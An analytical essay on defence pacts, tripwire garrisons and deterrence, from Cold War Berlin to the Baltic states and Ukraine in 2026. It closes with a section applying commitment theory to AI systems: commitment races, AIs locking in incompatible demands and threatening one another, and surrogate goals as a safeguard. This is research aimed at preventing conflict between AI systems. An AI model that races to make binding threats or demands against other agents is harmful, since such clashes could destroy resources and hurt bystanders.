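Comparing a country with itself before and after it signs a defence pact keeps its geography and most of its rivalries the same. But countries often sign pacts because they see danger coming. Suppose a hostile neighbour rearms, and a country's yearly risk of attack rises from 4% to 12%. If the country then signs a pact that reduces the risk to 8%, its risk will still be double what it was before the neighbour rearmed. The pact will seem to have provoked the neighbour even though it removed a third of the danger. The method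 also covers only the first few years of a pact. If an alliance works by slowly persuading an adversary to stop thinking about war, as Freedman believes NATO did, much of its effect will come later.

Leeds and Johnson's reply, *Theory, data, and deterrence*, showed that their finding survived many of the changes their critics had made. Another political scientist reanalysed both sides' data in *When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?* and argued that both had included cases that could not help settle the question. In this analysis, alliances provoked conflict only when the states involved had no recent history of conflict or alliances, and deterred it when they did.

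That pattern makes sense if what an adversary learns from a new alliance depends on its history with the country gaining an ally. If the two have already fought, the adversary knows that its opponent is hostile and mainly learns that the opponent now has help. If relations have been quiet, the alliance may be the first sign of hostile intentions. The evidence is only suggestive, but this distinction is more useful than an average over all alliances. Western Europe in 1949 and South Korea in 1953 both belonged to the first group.

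Johnson, Leeds and Ahra Wu later found that deterrence depends on how strong the allies are and how well their foreign policies agree, according to Rice News' *Allies' military strength, foreign-policy positions important for deterring potential challengers* (2015). An adversary has reason to consider both, since a strong ally may stay out if it disagrees about foreign policy, and a loyal ally may not make much difference if it is weak.

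More recent statistical work has also moved away from estimating a single average effect. *Not All Bonds Are Created Equal* (2025) uses a model that sorts pairs of countries into classes and allows the causes of disputes to differ by class. Alliances mattered in different ways across classes and were sometimes associated with more conflict. Because the model covers relations between two countries, it provides only indirect evidence about a third country's guarantee. Williams mentions another 2025 attempt, by Choi, to settle the dispute over defence pacts, and expects more to follow.

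Beckley's *The Myth of Entangling Alliances* examines whether alliances pull the guarantor into wars. It covers American conflicts over several decades and finds that alliance commitments drew the United States into far fewer of them than many observers assume. The commitments may have deterred attacks, so that Washington rarely had to honour them, or they may have bound Washington only loosely, which would fit the wording of Article 5. Counting the wars cannot separate these explanations, because few wars would occur under either.

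### Nuclear promises and nuclear warheads

Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014), in *Signaling Alliance Commitments*, tried to compare tying hands with sinking costs. They examined nuclear powers' public promises to defend an ally and the more expensive step of putting nuclear weapons on the ally's territory. Their summary, *To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs* (2014), explains that they used declassified documents and other historical sources to identify 23 foreign nuclear deployments between 1945 and 2000, then examined whether the host countries were less likely to be attacked.

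Fuhrmann and Sechser found that countries with a nuclear-armed ally were much less likely to be attacked, and that the effect was stronger than for ordinary alliances. Stationing warheads on an ally's soil made no detectable difference to the likelihood of attack. They concluded that alliance commitments deterred attacks as well as deployments did, and that the United States could protect its European allies just as well without keeping nuclear bombs there.

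If an alliance counts as tying hands and a deployment as sinking costs, this is some of the better evidence for Fearon's view that tying hands works better. It also counts against the common belief that adversaries ignore promises unless something expensive backs them.

But neither policy is purely one kind of signal. A government that stations weapons abroad has to keep paying for them, and *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* points out that the idea of a sunk cost does not fit a commitment to future spending very well. Warheads close to the front could also make it harder to keep a war from becoming nuclear, so they did more than show that Washington had spent money. The treaties, for their part, left a president free to decide how to respond. If alliances deter mainly through joint planning and training, as Reiter argues, that would also produce a strong effect for alliances and a weak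 one for warheads.

The finding about warheads also rests on few cases. As an invented example, suppose that the 23 deployments add up to about 400 years of hosting nuclear weapons, and that the hosts would otherwise have had a 1% chance of attack each year. One would expect four attacks if the weapons had no effect and two if they halved the risk. A record of exactly three attacks would be almost equally likely in both cases, at 20% and 18%. Failure to detect an effect is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

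Selection could hide a deterrent effect here too, because Washington put warheads in West Germany and South Korea, two of its most exposed allies. If those two countries suffered no more attacks than allies in safer places, the weapons may have helped. Some deployments were also secret, and a secret deployment can deter only if the adversary finds out about it.

We can learn little about tripwire forces from the study, because nobody expects the loss of a bomb to anger voters as the deaths of soldiers might.

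### Pressure short of war

Unlike the statistical work, Slack's dissertation, *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), studies small garrisons directly, by comparing cases. It argues that a tripwire ties the defender's hands through nationalism. People everywhere resent an attack on their own soldiers, and every government knows this, so an attacker should expect a response even if the garrison cost little to send.

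The surveys in the previous section give some reason to doubt that nationalism is so strong, at least in the United States. But Slack also requires strong reinforcements behind the garrison, and an attacker holds back partly because those reinforcements would stop it from keeping the territory. In Snyder's terms, this is deterrence by denial as much as by punishment. It also fits the RAND finding about heavy forces nearby, which are the obvious reinforcements for a small garrison.

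On this account, a garrison with no army behind it should not deter a determined attacker. The advisers in South Korea did not deter the invasion in 1950, which is consistent with this account. But there was also no public commitment to defend the country, so the case does not show whether deterrence failed for lack of an army or lack of a commitment.

Slack also argues that an attacker deterred from open war may turn to methods that do not trip the wire. The restrictions on traffic to Berlin suggested the same, and the sinking of the *Cheonan* could be another example.

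If this is right, a study that counts every dispute equally can be badly wrong about a tripwire's effect. Suppose a country would otherwise face eight border incidents and two invasions. A garrison prevents both invasions, but the frustrated neighbour causes five more incidents, so the number of disputes rises from ten to thirteen. A researcher who counted disputes would call the garrison a provocation, although most people in the country would welcome it.

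The RAND studies avoid this mistake by separating levels of conflict, and both found more low-level disputes in some places with American troops. This may be the kind of substitution that Slack describes. It may also reflect friction between armies operating close together, or the fact that the United States sends troops to places with many disputes. Whatever the cause, more small disputes need not mean a greater risk of war. RAND's estimates of how often wars occur already include those that grow out of small disputes.

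### Which findings survive the selection problem

Governments tend to send troops to threatened places, which would normally make the troops look less effective than they are. The link between nearby heavy forces and fewer serious disputes appears despite this bias, so it is probably not just a product of Washington's choice of dangerous regions. The unusual stability of Cold War Europe could still explain part of it. It is reasonable to believe that large, capable forces deter on average, but not that they reduce risk equally everywhere.

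The evidence that American troops provoke low-level disputes is weaker, because the same bias could produce it even if the troops provoked none. The second RAND study also adds less support to the first than it seems to, because it used the same approach and many of the same conflicts.

A nuclear guarantee probably deters attack. West Germany and South Korea were both risky countries to guarantee, and neither was invaded while it had a guarantee. But a great power can also refuse to guarantee a country that it expects to have to fight for, which would make guarantees look more effective than they are. For ordinary defence pacts, whether the average effect is positive or negative depends on the research design, so the average is a poor guide to any particular alliance.

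None of the statistical studies isolates the effect of a small garrison backed by a firm public promise, the arrangement Schelling admired in West Berlin. Few such garrisons have existed, and the United States chose where to put most of them. Even a complete list of them might be too short to reveal a moderate effect.

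## Ukraine and the Baltic states

Since 2017 NATO has kept at least a thousand foreign soldiers in each of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, backed by a public promise to defend all three. This is the closest thing today to Schelling's West Berlin. Ukraine faces the same adversary, but it had no defence treaty when Russia invaded in February 2022, and the last American military advisers had left less than two weeks earlier. Russia has not attacked the Baltic states. The contrast seems to support Schelling strongly, though the two cases also differ in ways other than promises and soldiers.

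### What Ukraine received in 1994

When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads, though Moscow kept control of their use. Ukraine agreed to give them up, and on 5 December 1994 its president signed the Budapest Memorandum with the leaders of Russia, Britain and the United States. The *Memorandum on security assurances* (1994), to use the opening words of its formal title, accompanied Ukraine's entry into the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a country without nuclear weapons.

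The three powers promised to respect Ukraine's borders and to refrain from using force or economic coercion against it. They also promised to seek immediate action by the UN Security Council if Ukraine suffered aggression "in which nuclear weapons are used", and to consult if questions arose about the commitments. None of them promised to defend Ukraine, and Russia could veto Security Council action.

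The English title of the 1994 Budapest Memorandum uses the word "assurances", while the equally valid Russian and Ukrainian titles use words that mean "guarantees". American diplomats had insisted on the weaker English word because a guarantee suggested a duty to fight. In 2014 Russia seized Crimea and sent troops into eastern Ukraine. Ukraine, Britain and the United States held consultations that March, but Russia did not attend.

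Russia broke the promises it made in the Budapest Memorandum. Britain and the United States kept theirs, but they had promised little. Ukraine never had a security guarantee, so the memorandum is poor evidence that such guarantees fail.

In April 2008 NATO's leaders declared that Ukraine and Georgia would become members, but set no date. The declaration protected neither country in the meantime, and it gave Moscow a reason to act before they joined. In the first section's formula, it made peace less valuable to the attacker without making an attack more dangerous for it. Russia invaded Georgia four months later, though Russia and Georgia also had older quarrels.

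### The advisers who left

In early 2022 about 160 members of the Florida National Guard were training Ukrainian soldiers, mainly at Yavoriv, near the Polish border. The Pentagon ordered them out on 12 February, twelve days before Russia invaded. President Biden had already ruled out sending American troops to fight in Ukraine. When an interviewer asked whether he might send some to rescue stranded Americans, he said it would be a world war if Americans and Russians started shooting at one another.

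In *Conclusions*, the last chapter of *Untied Hands*, Reiter (2025) counts this withdrawal among the events that his theory explains. A government that wanted to tie its hands would have left the advisers in place. The American government removed them so that a few deaths would not draw it into a war it had decided to avoid, much as Eisenhower had suspended the Berlin convoys. Both precautions also suggest that officials thought such deaths would be hard to ignore.

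Leaving the 160 soldiers in place would probably not have stopped an invasion for which Russia had already assembled well over 100,000 troops. Suppose that it would have cut the chance of an attack from 80% to 75%, but raised the chance that an attack would spread into a war between Russia and the United States from 2% to 10%. The overall risk of that larger war would have risen from 1.6% to 7.5%. These figures are invented, but they show why a tripwire is a bad tool late in a crisis, when the adversary has probably already made its decision. Like the soldiers in Ukraine, the American advisers in South Korea in 1950 had no public commitment behind them, and they did not deter the North Korean invasion.

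Ukraine's own army was strong enough to save Kyiv, but it did not deter Russia's 2022 invasion. Vladimir Putin seems to have expected a quick victory. This weakens the case for treating larger forces as a reliable substitute for a credible promise, because forces do not deter an attacker who underestimates them.

### Four battlegroups

The Baltic states regained their independence in 1991 and joined NATO in 2004. For the next ten years, the allies protected them mostly with the treaty and a few fighter aircraft. After Russia seized Crimea, the United States began rotating small units through the region. President Obama said in Tallinn in September 2014 that defending the Baltic capitals was as important as defending Berlin, Paris and London.

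In 2016 the allies agreed to send a battlegroup, a reinforced battalion of roughly a thousand soldiers, to each Baltic state and to Poland. Britain led the one in Estonia, Canada the one in Latvia, Germany the one in Lithuania and the United States the one in Poland. The troops arrived in 2017 and served in rotation, partly because NATO had told Russia in 1997 that it did not plan to permanently station substantial combat forces in new member states.

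NATO made the battlegroups multinational so that an attacker would have to kill soldiers from many countries at once. It is less certain that this binds the United States, the most important ally. If voters care most about their own dead, as Fetzer and colleagues' work on Afghanistan suggests, the loss of a British and French force in Estonia would put more pressure on London and Paris than on Washington. But the attacker would still have to be confident that none of these governments would fight, and that a war with one of them would not bring in the others.

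### Riga and Tallinn in 60 hours

Between summer 2014 and spring 2015, the RAND Corporation ran a series of war games to test how long a defence of the Baltic states might last, with military and civilian experts playing both sides. Shlapak and Johnson reported in *Reinforcing Deterrence on NATO's Eastern Flank* that Russian forces reached the outskirts of Riga, Tallinn or both within 36 to 60 hours in every game.

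NATO's side had about a week of warning and used it to fly in light infantry. It was not hopelessly outnumbered, with 12 manoeuvre battalions against Russia's 22, but seven of the 12 were lightly equipped Estonian and Latvian units. NATO had no tanks in the field, and no independent artillery units against ten Russian artillery battalions. The Russian players could drive around the defending infantry, which was often unable even to retreat. NATO aircraft did serious damage but ran out of time because nothing on the ground slowed the advance.

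Geography made the defence harder. Tallinn is about 200 km by road from the Russian border and almost 600 km from Poland. Reinforcements from Poland would also have to pass between Belarus and the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, through a corridor within range of artillery on both sides.

A quick defeat would leave NATO with three bad options. It could assemble an army and try to retake the territory, which Russia might by then have annexed. It could threaten nuclear war, but Shlapak and Johnson doubted that Moscow would believe the United States would sacrifice New York to save Riga. Or it could accept the loss. They estimated that about seven brigades (units of several thousand soldiers each), three of them with heavy armour, could prevent a quick defeat at a cost of around $2.7 billion a year. Those brigades could not have held the region indefinitely, but they could have made the war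 a long one.

A wargame that begins with an invasion cannot show whether a garrison would have prevented it. Schelling never expected the West Berlin garrison to hold, so a believer in tripwires can accept that the Baltic states would fall in three days. The result still damages the case for tripwires, because NATO's choices would then be so unpleasant that its leaders might accept the loss even after their soldiers had died, and a Russian planner could foresee this.

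The analyst Michael Kofman criticised the study at length, and RAND's *In Defense of a Wargame* (2016) defended it. One harsh assumption was that Poland would keep its army at home to guard its own territory. In November 2026 the Polish news site Onet reported that Warsaw was ready to send troops to the Baltic states at once after a Russian armed provocation, without waiting for NATO to invoke Article 5, according to UNN's *Germany will deploy a full-fledged combat brigade in Lithuania*. The Russian army also performed worse in 2022 than in the games, failing to take Kyiv, which is well under 200 km from the Belarusian border. But Ukraine had an army many times the size of Estonia's and is a much larger country.

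### From tripwire to brigade

In June 2022 Kaja Kallas, then prime minister of Estonia, complained that under NATO's plans Russia would overrun her country and the alliance would liberate it only after 180 days. By then the world had seen the bodies of murdered civilians in Bucha, a town outside Kyiv that Russian troops had held for about a month. Later in June the allies agreed to enlarge the battlegroups to brigades "where and when required".

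Germany has gone furthest, moving an armoured brigade to Lithuania in its first permanent deployment of this kind since the Second World War. AP's *Germany prepares to deploy almost 5,000 troops in Lithuania next year*, published in December 2026, gives a planned strength of 4,800 soldiers and 200 civilians, most of whom will arrive in the second half of 2027. Fakti.bg's *Germany to Deploy Air Defense Systems in Lithuania in 2027* reports that the NATO battlegroup in Lithuania became part of the brigade in February 2026.

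Germany has struggled to find the soldiers for its Lithuania brigade. Just over a third of them were in Lithuania by June 2026, according to Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Pistorius bei Bundeswehr-Übung in Litauen* (2026). That month, Banser's *Germany struggles to recruit personnel for its Lithuania brigade* (2026) reported that the posts were becoming harder to fill. By September the defence minister, Boris Pistorius, was ordering some soldiers to go (Walsroder Zeitung's *Litauen*). If Germany has this much trouble staffing one brigade in peacetime, the target of seven is a long way off.

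NATO's turn to larger forces shows that its planners no longer want to rely on a tripwire alone, but not that the tripwire had failed, since Russia had not attacked the battlegroups. Even if a tripwire made allied intervention certain, the host country would be liberated only after an occupation, and after Bucha Estonians no longer found that acceptable. The invasion of Ukraine had also shown that Putin would take an enormous gamble on bad information. A tripwire deters only an attacker who correctly predicts that allied governments will decide to fight, but a brigade can also slow down one who predicts wrongly.

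The planners may also have wanted insurance against unreliable American support. Healey's remark about reassuring Europeans applies here, because Lithuania could find a larger force worth the cost even if a smaller one would deter Russia.

The brigade will add military strength and bind the German government more tightly than the battlegroup did. Some of the soldiers will bring their families, and Germany and Lithuania are spending well over a billion euros on a base at Rūdninkai, 40 km south of Vilnius. A chancellor could let a rotation lapse quietly, but bringing home thousands of households would be a public retreat.

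### The American gap of 2026

Troop rotations can easily lapse, as happened in Lithuania in 2026. More than 1,000 American troops left in June without replacements while the Pentagon reviewed its forces in Europe. A little over 100 Americans stayed through the summer, according to Daily Baltic's *Two US Army battalions arrive in Lithuania* (2026). Defence24's *US troops are returning to Lithuania* reports that the American presence in Estonia had also fallen sharply. In November, an armoured battalion and an engineering battalion arrived in Lithuania with about 1,000 soldiers in total.

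Russia did not attack during the five-month gap, but that proves very little about deterrence, because German troops were still there, much of the Russian army was busy in Ukraine, and the treaty had not changed. The gap is better evidence that rotating deployments leave an American president most of his freedom to choose, since he can remove the tripwire by not sending the next unit. Lithuania has asked for a permanent American base and offered to pay for it, and in October Trump said the United States would "certainly look at" the idea.

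The wider American presence in Europe has also shrunk. El Cronista's *US troops are leaving Germany as Donald Trump meets Vladimir Putin* puts it at about 78,000 troops on 30 September 2026, down from about 90,000 two years earlier and just over 100,000 after the 2022 invasion. Under the defence law for fiscal year 2026, the number cannot stay below 76,000 for more than 45 days unless the Pentagon assesses the risks, consults the allies and then waits 60 days. Like the rule for South Korea, this slows a withdrawal but does not forbid it.

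European governments had feared a cut of up to 25,000 troops. By November, people familiar with the Pentagon's review expected a cut of about 5,000, mostly from Germany, with more troops for the countries nearest Russia (The Straits Times' *Pentagon eyes smaller troop cuts across Europe in reversal* (2026)). One reason, they said, was the use of European bases in the war against Iran. That use is a reason to keep troops in Europe, but it is unrelated to binding the United States to defend Estonia. The review had been due to finish on 1 December, and Roderick-Fitch, in *Pentagon Mum On European Troop Review Timeline As Spain Ousts Socialist PM*, reported that the Pentagon had set no new date.

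### Troops for Ukraine after a ceasefire

Since 2025 Britain and France have led a "coalition of the willing" that plans to send soldiers to Ukraine once the fighting stops. On 6 January 2026 their leaders and President Zelensky signed a declaration of intent in Paris. The planned force, called the Multinational Force Ukraine, would set up military hubs across the country, protect weapons stores, help rebuild the Ukrainian army and make the sky and sea safer. volny.centrum.cz's *Zelenskyj odmítá misi NATO, evropské vojáky po příměří ale chce* lists three conditions for sending it: a ceasefire or peace agreement, a request from Kyiv, and security guarantees that are already legally and politically binding.

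The coalition has made concrete preparations. A British general, Tom Bateman, took command of the force from a French officer in July 2026, according to the UK government's *UK takes command of multinational force for Ukraine*. In November, about 2,800 troops from 11 countries rehearsed in Poland, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Coalition of the Willing kicks off first exercise for post-war Ukraine deployment*. But the coalition has not published how many soldiers would go or which countries would send them, and Poland has repeatedly refused to send its own troops into Ukraine.

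Ukraine's army has several hundred thousand soldiers, so a foreign contingent of realistic size would not change the local balance of power by itself. It could help indirectly by training Ukrainians. Otherwise, its effect would depend on how London and Paris would respond if Russia killed some of its soldiers. The Week's *‘Coalition of the willing’ to hold first military exercise* (2026) notes that the coalition has not specified the rules of engagement, and that Putin has called any such troops "legitimate targets". The Paris declaration allows the troops to use force to carry out their mission and protect themselves, but this is well short of a promise to go to war for Ukraine.

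These soldiers would have less treaty protection than those in Lithuania. The North Atlantic Treaty covers members' forces only in certain places, and Ukraine is not one of them, so a missile strike on a British hub near Lviv would not oblige any other ally to help. Zelensky has preferred a coalition for the good practical reason that any one of NATO's 32 members could block a NATO mission. The drawback is that the United States has no part in the force, though several of the force's supporters, including Zelensky, doubt that it could manage without American help.

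If the force can arrive only after a ceasefire, and Russia strongly objects to it, Russia has one more reason to keep fighting. Euromaidan Press reported that early in 2026 a growing number of coalition members privately conceded that their contributions depended on Moscow's approval. A garrison that needs the adversary's permission to arrive is a weak commitment, although it might become a stronger one once it was in place. Western governments have also spent years avoiding a direct fight with Russia over Ukraine, and Moscow could reasonably expect them to keep doing so.

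### Would Russia have attacked the Baltic states anyway?

Putting Russia's neighbours side by side makes the guarantee look important and the garrisons much less so.

| Country and period | Defence guarantee | Foreign ground troops | What Russia did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia, 2008 | None | A few American trainers | Invaded |
| Ukraine, 2014 | None | None | Seized Crimea and fought in the east |
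| Ukraine, 2022 | None | Trainers, withdrawn before the attack | Launched a full-scale invasion |
| Finland, until 2023 | None | None | Did not invade |
| Baltic states, 2004 to early 2014 | NATO | None in regular deployment | Did not invade |
| Baltic states, since 2017 | NATO | Battlegroups, later larger forces | Did not invade |

The Baltic states had a treaty but no regular garrison for ten years, including during the war in Georgia. The battlegroups therefore cannot explain why the Baltic states were not invaded in that period. This fits Fuhrmann and Sechser's finding that nuclear-armed allies deter attacks whether or not they station warheads in the country they protect. It is harder to know whether the treaty prevented an invasion.

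Local military strength cannot explain why Russia invaded Ukraine but not the Baltic states, because Ukraine was far stronger. Russia's interests might explain it. Putin has written that Russians and Ukrainians are one people, and he has never said the same of Estonians. Ukraine also has Crimea, with its Russian naval base, and had about seven times as many people as the three Baltic states together. Estonia and Latvia have large Russian-speaking minorities, which gave Moscow a possible pretext for invasion, but this does not show that Moscow wanted to conquer them. Russia also did not invade Finland before it joined NATO in 2023, so Russia does not invade every neighbour that lacks a guarantee.

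NATO's choice of members also makes it hard to tell whether its guarantees deter Russia. The alliance admitted the Baltic states when Russia was weak and objected relatively mildly, and it kept Ukraine waiting partly because Russia objected so strongly. As in the previous section's case of a great power that mostly guarantees safe countries, guarantees would seem to work even if they did nothing.

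Suppose there was a 10% chance that Russia would have invaded the Baltic states by now if they had not joined NATO. Even with a useless guarantee, they would have had a 90% chance of avoiding invasion, so their survival is little evidence that the guarantee works. If the chance of invasion was instead 50%, peace is twice as likely with a guarantee that always works as with one that never does, which is some evidence for the guarantee but far from proof.

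Russia's conduct towards Poland is better evidence, because Russia has an obvious motive to attack it. Most Western weapons for Ukraine have passed through Poland, and Russia would benefit greatly from destroying them before they crossed the border. In March 2022 Russian missiles killed dozens of people at the Yavoriv base, where the American advisers had been working a month earlier. Russia has bombed such targets on the Ukrainian side of the border throughout the war but has not openly bombed the depots and airfields on the Polish side. Fear of war with NATO is by far the simplest explanation. This suggests that the NATO guarantee deters Russia, but it doesn't show that small garrisons do, since Poland has a large army and thousands of American soldiers.

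Pressure below the level of war has continued in the Baltic states. On 5 September 2014, two days after Obama's speech in Tallinn, Russian agents seized an Estonian security officer near the border and took him to Moscow, where he spent a year in custody. In May 2026 a drone alarm sent the people of Vilnius, including members of parliament, into shelters. On 11 November NATO fighters took off to meet another drone that had flown into Lithuania, according to volny.centrum.cz's *Abramsy v Pabradė, dron nad Litvou. Do země dorazila nová rotace USA*. Not every incident is evidence of Russian intent, because a drone may stray across a border by accident, especially near a war with heavy electronic jamming.

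Watts, Rooney and colleagues (2022), in *Deterrence and Escalation in Competition with Russia*, studied whether American forces in Europe discourage this kind of pressure. They found that troops were more consistently associated with deterrence than exercises or military agreements were, but that newly arrived troops could make their hosts a target. Exercises were more likely to provoke Russia, especially close to its border. Russian reactions often came long afterwards, so it is difficult to say what provoked them. If these findings are right, a garrison that stays in place should provoke Russia less than one that repeatedly leaves and returns.

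## AI systems that can bind themselves

Governments bind themselves clumsily, since a garrison takes months to deploy and the government that sent it can still decide not to fight after its soldiers have died. An AI system might bind itself faster and more firmly by altering its own code, or by handing the decision to a second system whose instructions others can inspect. Several researchers who study bargaining between AI systems regard this ability as a danger, although Schelling's theory seems to imply that it would help keep the peace.

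### Bullies and cowards

Kokotajlo's warning in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), an essay that many later writers cite, concerns agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how the present situation came about. He calls these agents bullies and cowards because they threaten anyone likely to give in, and give in to credible threats themselves unless they fear that doing so will invite more.

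When two AI systems that can bind themselves meet, the one that has already committed has a large advantage. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses, so a driver who visibly throws away his steering wheel wins. Similarly, an agent that has committed to demanding most of a pie can expect a flexible rival to accept what is left.

Agents that rush to commit do so knowing less. They would all be better off learning more about the world and each other first, but each gains individually by committing early. Kokotajlo adds that an agent can commit "first" by doing so before it considers its rival, even if the rival commits earlier in time. Careful thought then becomes a handicap, because an agent that works out that its rival has locked in a demand has a reason to yield unless it has already committed. He expects the pressure to commit early to be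 strongest between agents that never communicate and instead bargain by predicting each other's reasoning. This is the most speculative part of the essay, and the rest of the argument does not depend on it.

In Kokotajlo's main example, two well-meaning AI systems each resolve to resist and punish bullies, but one counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they become locked into a war.

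The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are both respectable rules for a fair division, but they can differ a lot. Suppose two systems must divide 100 units of computing power, and the first could use all of it but the second could use only 50. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives each of them 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, here two-thirds, so the first gets 66.7 and the second 33.3. If each system has adopted the rule that favours it, together they insist on 116.7 units, even though each demand is fair under a standard rule.

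Kokotajlo described his claims as strong but weakly held, and wrote that he was not certain the problem was big. He later added a note calling the problem one of the most important things to think about.

### Two demands for 60%

The Center on Long-Term Risk (2026), which studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict between powerful AI systems, gives a simpler example in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*. Two AIs contest a resource, and each can lock a successor into demanding 60% of it. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either discovers that the other has done the same.

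Some invented payoffs show how often this might happen. If neither AI commits, they split the resource 50/50. If only one commits, it gets 60 and the other accepts 40. If both commit, they fight and destroy the resource. Let q be the chance that the other AI commits. Committing is then worth

60 × (1 − q),

and holding back is worth

50 × (1 − q) + 40 × q.

The two are equal when q is 20%. If each AI commits with that probability, both commit 4% of the time, exactly one does so 32% of the time, and neither does so in the remaining 64%. Each gets 48 on average, which is 2 less than if nobody could commit at all. (There are also two lopsided equilibria, in which one AI always commits and the other never does.)

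The first section's example from Slantchev, of two countries in a crisis, produced the same percentages because it is the same game. If you subtract 50 from each payoff here and divide the result by 10, you get his payoffs.

The danger grows quickly with the size of the demand, as the table shows for the equilibrium in which both AIs behave alike.

| Demand | Chance that each AI commits | Chance that both do | Average payoff to each |
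|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20% | 4% | 48 |
| 70 | 40% | 16% | 42 |
| 80 | 60% | 36% | 32 |
| 90 | 80% | 64% | 18 |

A larger demand increases the reward for being the only side to commit. It also leaves the other side so little that yielding is hardly better than fighting.

If the fight harms the AIs themselves, they become more cautious. Suppose each loses 100 in a clash over 60%, instead of just ending up with nothing. Each then commits less than 7% of the time, and they clash about 0.4% of the time. Harm to bystanders in a war between two AI systems makes the systems more cautious only if they care about those people.

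The 4% figure also assumes that each AI correctly estimates what the other will do. Committing is the better choice for an AI whenever it thinks the chance that its rival has committed is below 20%. If both think the chance is 10%, both will commit and a clash is certain. Two AIs that underestimate this chance are much more dangerous than two that estimate it correctly.

Faster verification would help, but the race to commit first could cancel the benefit. Suppose each AI locks in its demand at a random moment during a ten-hour period and needs an hour to verify what the other has done. The chance that they commit within an hour of each other, and so collide, is 19%. Cutting the verification time to six minutes reduces that chance to 2%. But if both AIs then hurry to commit within the first hour, it returns to 19%.

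Each AI could instead promise to drop its demand if it finds that the other has made an incompatible one. The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that this would work, because a rival that knows a commitment is revocable can exploit it. The payoffs above support this doubt. An AI that makes a revocable demand for 60 gets 60 against an uncommitted AI, 50 against an AI that makes the same revocable demand, and 40 against one that makes a fixed demand. A revocable demand is therefore at least as good as no commitment in every case, so both AIs would make one rather than stay uncommitted. But choosing between a revocable and a fixed demand has the same payoffs as the original choice between no commitment and a fixed demand, so each AI would still make a fixed demand 20% of the time.

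### Promises to fight only if attacked

Now suppose each AI holds half of the resource and commits only to fighting if the other tries to take that half. These commitments never conflict, even if both AIs make them at the same moment without seeing each other's move. Neither has to rush to commit first, because the second to commit still keeps its half. In the 60% case, by contrast, the second to commit gets 40% instead of 60%.

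This works only while the two AIs agree on the boundary between their halves. If each believes that 60% of the resource is rightfully its own and commits to defend it, their claims overlap by 20% of the resource. These commitments are equivalent to the two 60% demands, though both AIs would sincerely describe them as defensive.

The dispute over access to West Berlin was of this kind. Both sides knew where the city ended, but they disagreed about who had the right to control the roads to it. If a Western convoy had driven through an East German barrier, each side could have accused the other of attacking. The crises of 1958 and 1961 were largely about these routes and the city's status.

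### Five differences from the Cold War

The Cold War is an obvious counterexample to the warning about commitment races, since two heavily armed blocs made firm promises to fight and did not go to war with each other in Europe. But those promises differed from the 60% demands in at least five ways. The table also includes Khrushchev's 1961 promise to sign a separate treaty with East Germany, which has more in common with the AI example.

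| Feature | Western guarantee to West Berlin | Khrushchev's treaty promise | Two AIs demanding 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive or demanding | Defensive | Demanding | Demanding |
| Visible or hidden | Visible for years | Public | Hidden until the other AI verifies it |
| Made in turn or at once | In turn | In turn, with Kennedy's answer weeks later | At once |
| Revisable or fixed | Revisable at a political cost | Revisable, and he dropped it | Fixed |
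| Tied to an agreed boundary | Yes at the city's edge, no on the roads | No | No |

Changing one feature of the AI example at a time shows how much each one matters. If the AIs commit in turn and each can see what the other has done, they never clash. The first takes 60 and the second accepts 40, which gives both a strong reason to commit first. Visibility helps less if they commit at the same time, because neither has a commitment to see yet. Making the commitments revisable changes little if the AIs can still make fixed ones. Making them defensive removes the conflict if the AIs agree on a boundary, but does nothing if they disagree.

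An agreed boundary therefore does the most to make commitments safe, but it is also the Cold War feature that AI systems are least likely to have. Armies had drawn the line through Germany by 1945, years before anyone promised to defend it. Two AI systems bargaining over computing power, or over the values of a future system, might have no existing boundary to defend.

Korea broadly fits this ranking. In the autumn of 1950 China could see the American army's strength but did not trust it to stop at the border, and attacked. Since 1953 the two Koreas have had a known line between them, and the North has not tried to conquer the South.

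It is harder to judge how useful an exit is. If Reiter is right that governments nearly always keep one, the Cold War offers little evidence about commitments that nobody can escape. If Khrushchev and Kennedy had been able to bind themselves in 1961 as tightly as the AIs in the example, neither could have backed down.

### Burning money instead

Safe Pareto improvements are a proposed way to reduce this danger. They change how agents bargain so that every party is better off, whatever strategies they started with. One kind is a surrogate goal, which gives a threatener something harmless to threaten.

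*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) explains surrogate goals with a story about two businesses. Bob has an AI agent that makes decisions for him. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob therefore instructs his agent to care exactly as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. This threat works equally well on the agent and would cost her the same to carry out, but Bob would lose nothing if she did.

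For illustration, suppose that the market is worth $300 to each of them, that the advertisements would cost Bob $500 in lost business, and that his agent gives in to 40% of threats. With the ordinary threat, Alice gains 0.4 × 300 − 0.6 × 100 = $60 on average, and Bob loses 0.4 × 300 + 0.6 × 500 = $420. With the surrogate threat, Alice still gains $60, but Bob loses only $120. If the agent reacts just as strongly when Alice burns $99, she gains slightly more than with the ordinary threat and has a reason to switch.

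Bob and Alice do not have to agree on who deserves the market, which matters because even reasonable parties may be unable to agree. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, show this with a game of Chicken. The winner gets 5 and the loser gets 1, both get 3 if both swerve, and both lose 9 if they crash. If each player expects to win, neither will accept a coin toss worth 3 on average, and no outcome gives both of them 5.

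Their solution is a substitute game in which a crash gives each player -2 instead of -9, the winner still gets 5, the loser gets 3, and both get 4 if both swerve. Every payoff is half the original plus 2.5, so the incentives are the same, and a player who expected to win the old game should expect to win the new one. Both can therefore accept the change without agreeing on who would have won. The players must be able to make credible joint commitments to carry out the results, which is a strong assumption. This particular method fails in the 60% example because every outcome except the clash already uses up the whole resource, so no player can improve on those outcomes without another losing.

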